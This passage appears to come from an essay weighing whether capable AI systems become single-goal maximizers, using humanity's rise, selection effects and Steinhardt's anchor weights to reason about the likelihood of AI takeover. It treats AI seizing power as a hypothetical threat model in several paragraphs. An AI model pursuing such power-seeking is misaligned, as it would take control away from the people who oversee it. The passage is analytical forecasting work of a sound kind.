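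One of DragonGod's critics gives a reason why people would be inconsistent even if very capable minds do become maximizers. The first species to build an industrial civilization is likely to be only just capable of it, with many biases left over from the conditions it evolved in. For such a species, building a more coherent successor may be quicker than becoming coherent itself. This is speculation, but it supports the calculation's assumption that people would look much the same with or without a higher threshold.

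A similar selection effect makes inference B look stronger than it is. A species that never gained much power would not have the writing, leisure and computers needed to discuss whether AI might take power. Suppose that under one theory 90% of species with human-like motives come to dominate their planet, and under another 1% do. Finding that a randomly chosen species of this kind is dominant would favour the first theory by 90 to 1. But if only dominant species can ask the question, any species that asks will find itself dominant under either theory, so humanity's own success doesn't favour either one.

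The rise of humanity therefore shows that inconsistent agents can gain power, but not that they usually do. Inference B, that danger does not require maximization, strictly needs only the first claim. Anyone who uses human history to estimate how likely an AI takeover is should allow for the selection effect. That effect doesn't explain everything people have done with their power, because a species could presumably discuss AI without having destroyed so much other wildlife or conquered Mexico.

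### People as one reference point

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, uses people as evidence without relying on them too heavily. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he recommends comparing future AI systems with several reference points, which he calls anchors. Current models are the obvious anchor, but models often gain abilities that nobody designed, so extending today's trends can mislead. People are useful because they can do things that current models can't but future models may learn to do.

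His third anchor is thought experiments, especially ones about a perfect optimizer, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories. These experiments leave out most of what researchers know about neural networks, but they can reveal problems that the other anchors miss.

The follow-up *Anchor Weights for ML* gives each anchor a rough weight: 4 for current models, 3 for complex systems, 2 for thought experiments, 0.5 for evolution and 0.3 for people. People get about 3% of the total because a single example, such as humanity, gets much less weight than a broad class.

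An invented case shows how little that is. Suppose current models suggest a 50% chance that very capable AI will be close to an ideal maximizer, thought experiments suggest 90%, and people suggest 10%. Using only those three anchors and Steinhardt's weights, the average is

(4 × 50% + 2 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%) / 6.3 = 61%.

Without people it would be 63%, so inference A would barely affect the forecast.

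One reader found it hard to assign weights without a more specific question, since AI systems will probably resemble people in some ways and not in others. Steinhardt replied that assigning numbers exposes disagreements that would otherwise go unstated. The reader's objection matters here because the two inferences concern different questions. A low weight for people seems reasonable for inference A, because current models cover a wide range of abilities and people cover only part of it. People deserve more weight for inference B, because they are the only agents known to have taken over countries, and a thought experiment about a perfect optimizer doesn't show what imperfect ones can do.

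An AI system could share people's ability to learn while having very different drives. This weakens the argument that people deserve more weight as evidence in general because a thinking machine belongs to a class that contains people and almost nothing else.

### Is strong coherence unnatural?

DragonGod's post makes a bolder claim than inference A, suggesting that strong coherence, meaning the pursuit of one fixed utility function, may be "anti-natural" to general intelligence. If so, minds that learn to act in a complicated world will tend not to be strongly coherent, whether evolution or engineers produce them.

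The argument relies on shard theory, since a mind that has learned many values tied to particular situations has no obvious reason to replace them with a single goal. DragonGod asks anyone who expects strong coherence to explain why people, animals and large AI models all lack it, and to give examples of systems that become more coherent as they grow. Mazeika and colleagues later found something like this, as larger models had fewer circular preferences, but having consistent stated preferences is a much weaker property than having a single fixed goal.

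A commenter questions DragonGod's claim that large models lack strong coherence. If the utility function has to be simple, a model trained to predict all kinds of text is not strongly coherent. If the function can be as broad as the training, the model may be quite coherent, since what it does in one context doesn't undermine what it does in another. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so DragonGod's claim is best read as a claim about simple functions.

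Another critic points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that wins at Go without getting distracted by anything else. AlphaZero shows that training can produce very single-minded behaviour when the world is small and the reward never changes, but it doesn't refute DragonGod's claim because it isn't a general intelligence. The critic accepts that strong coherence may be somewhat unnatural for much of current deep learning, but expects that existing methods plus "a clever trick or two" could produce a coherent agent.

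The critic compares waiting to see a strongly coherent system before working out how to make one safe to waiting for a rocket to reach space before learning how to steer it. DragonGod replies that just because a maximizer can be built doesn't mean that anyone will build one. This is a fair point about what usually happens, but the critic's worry would come true if just one developer built one.
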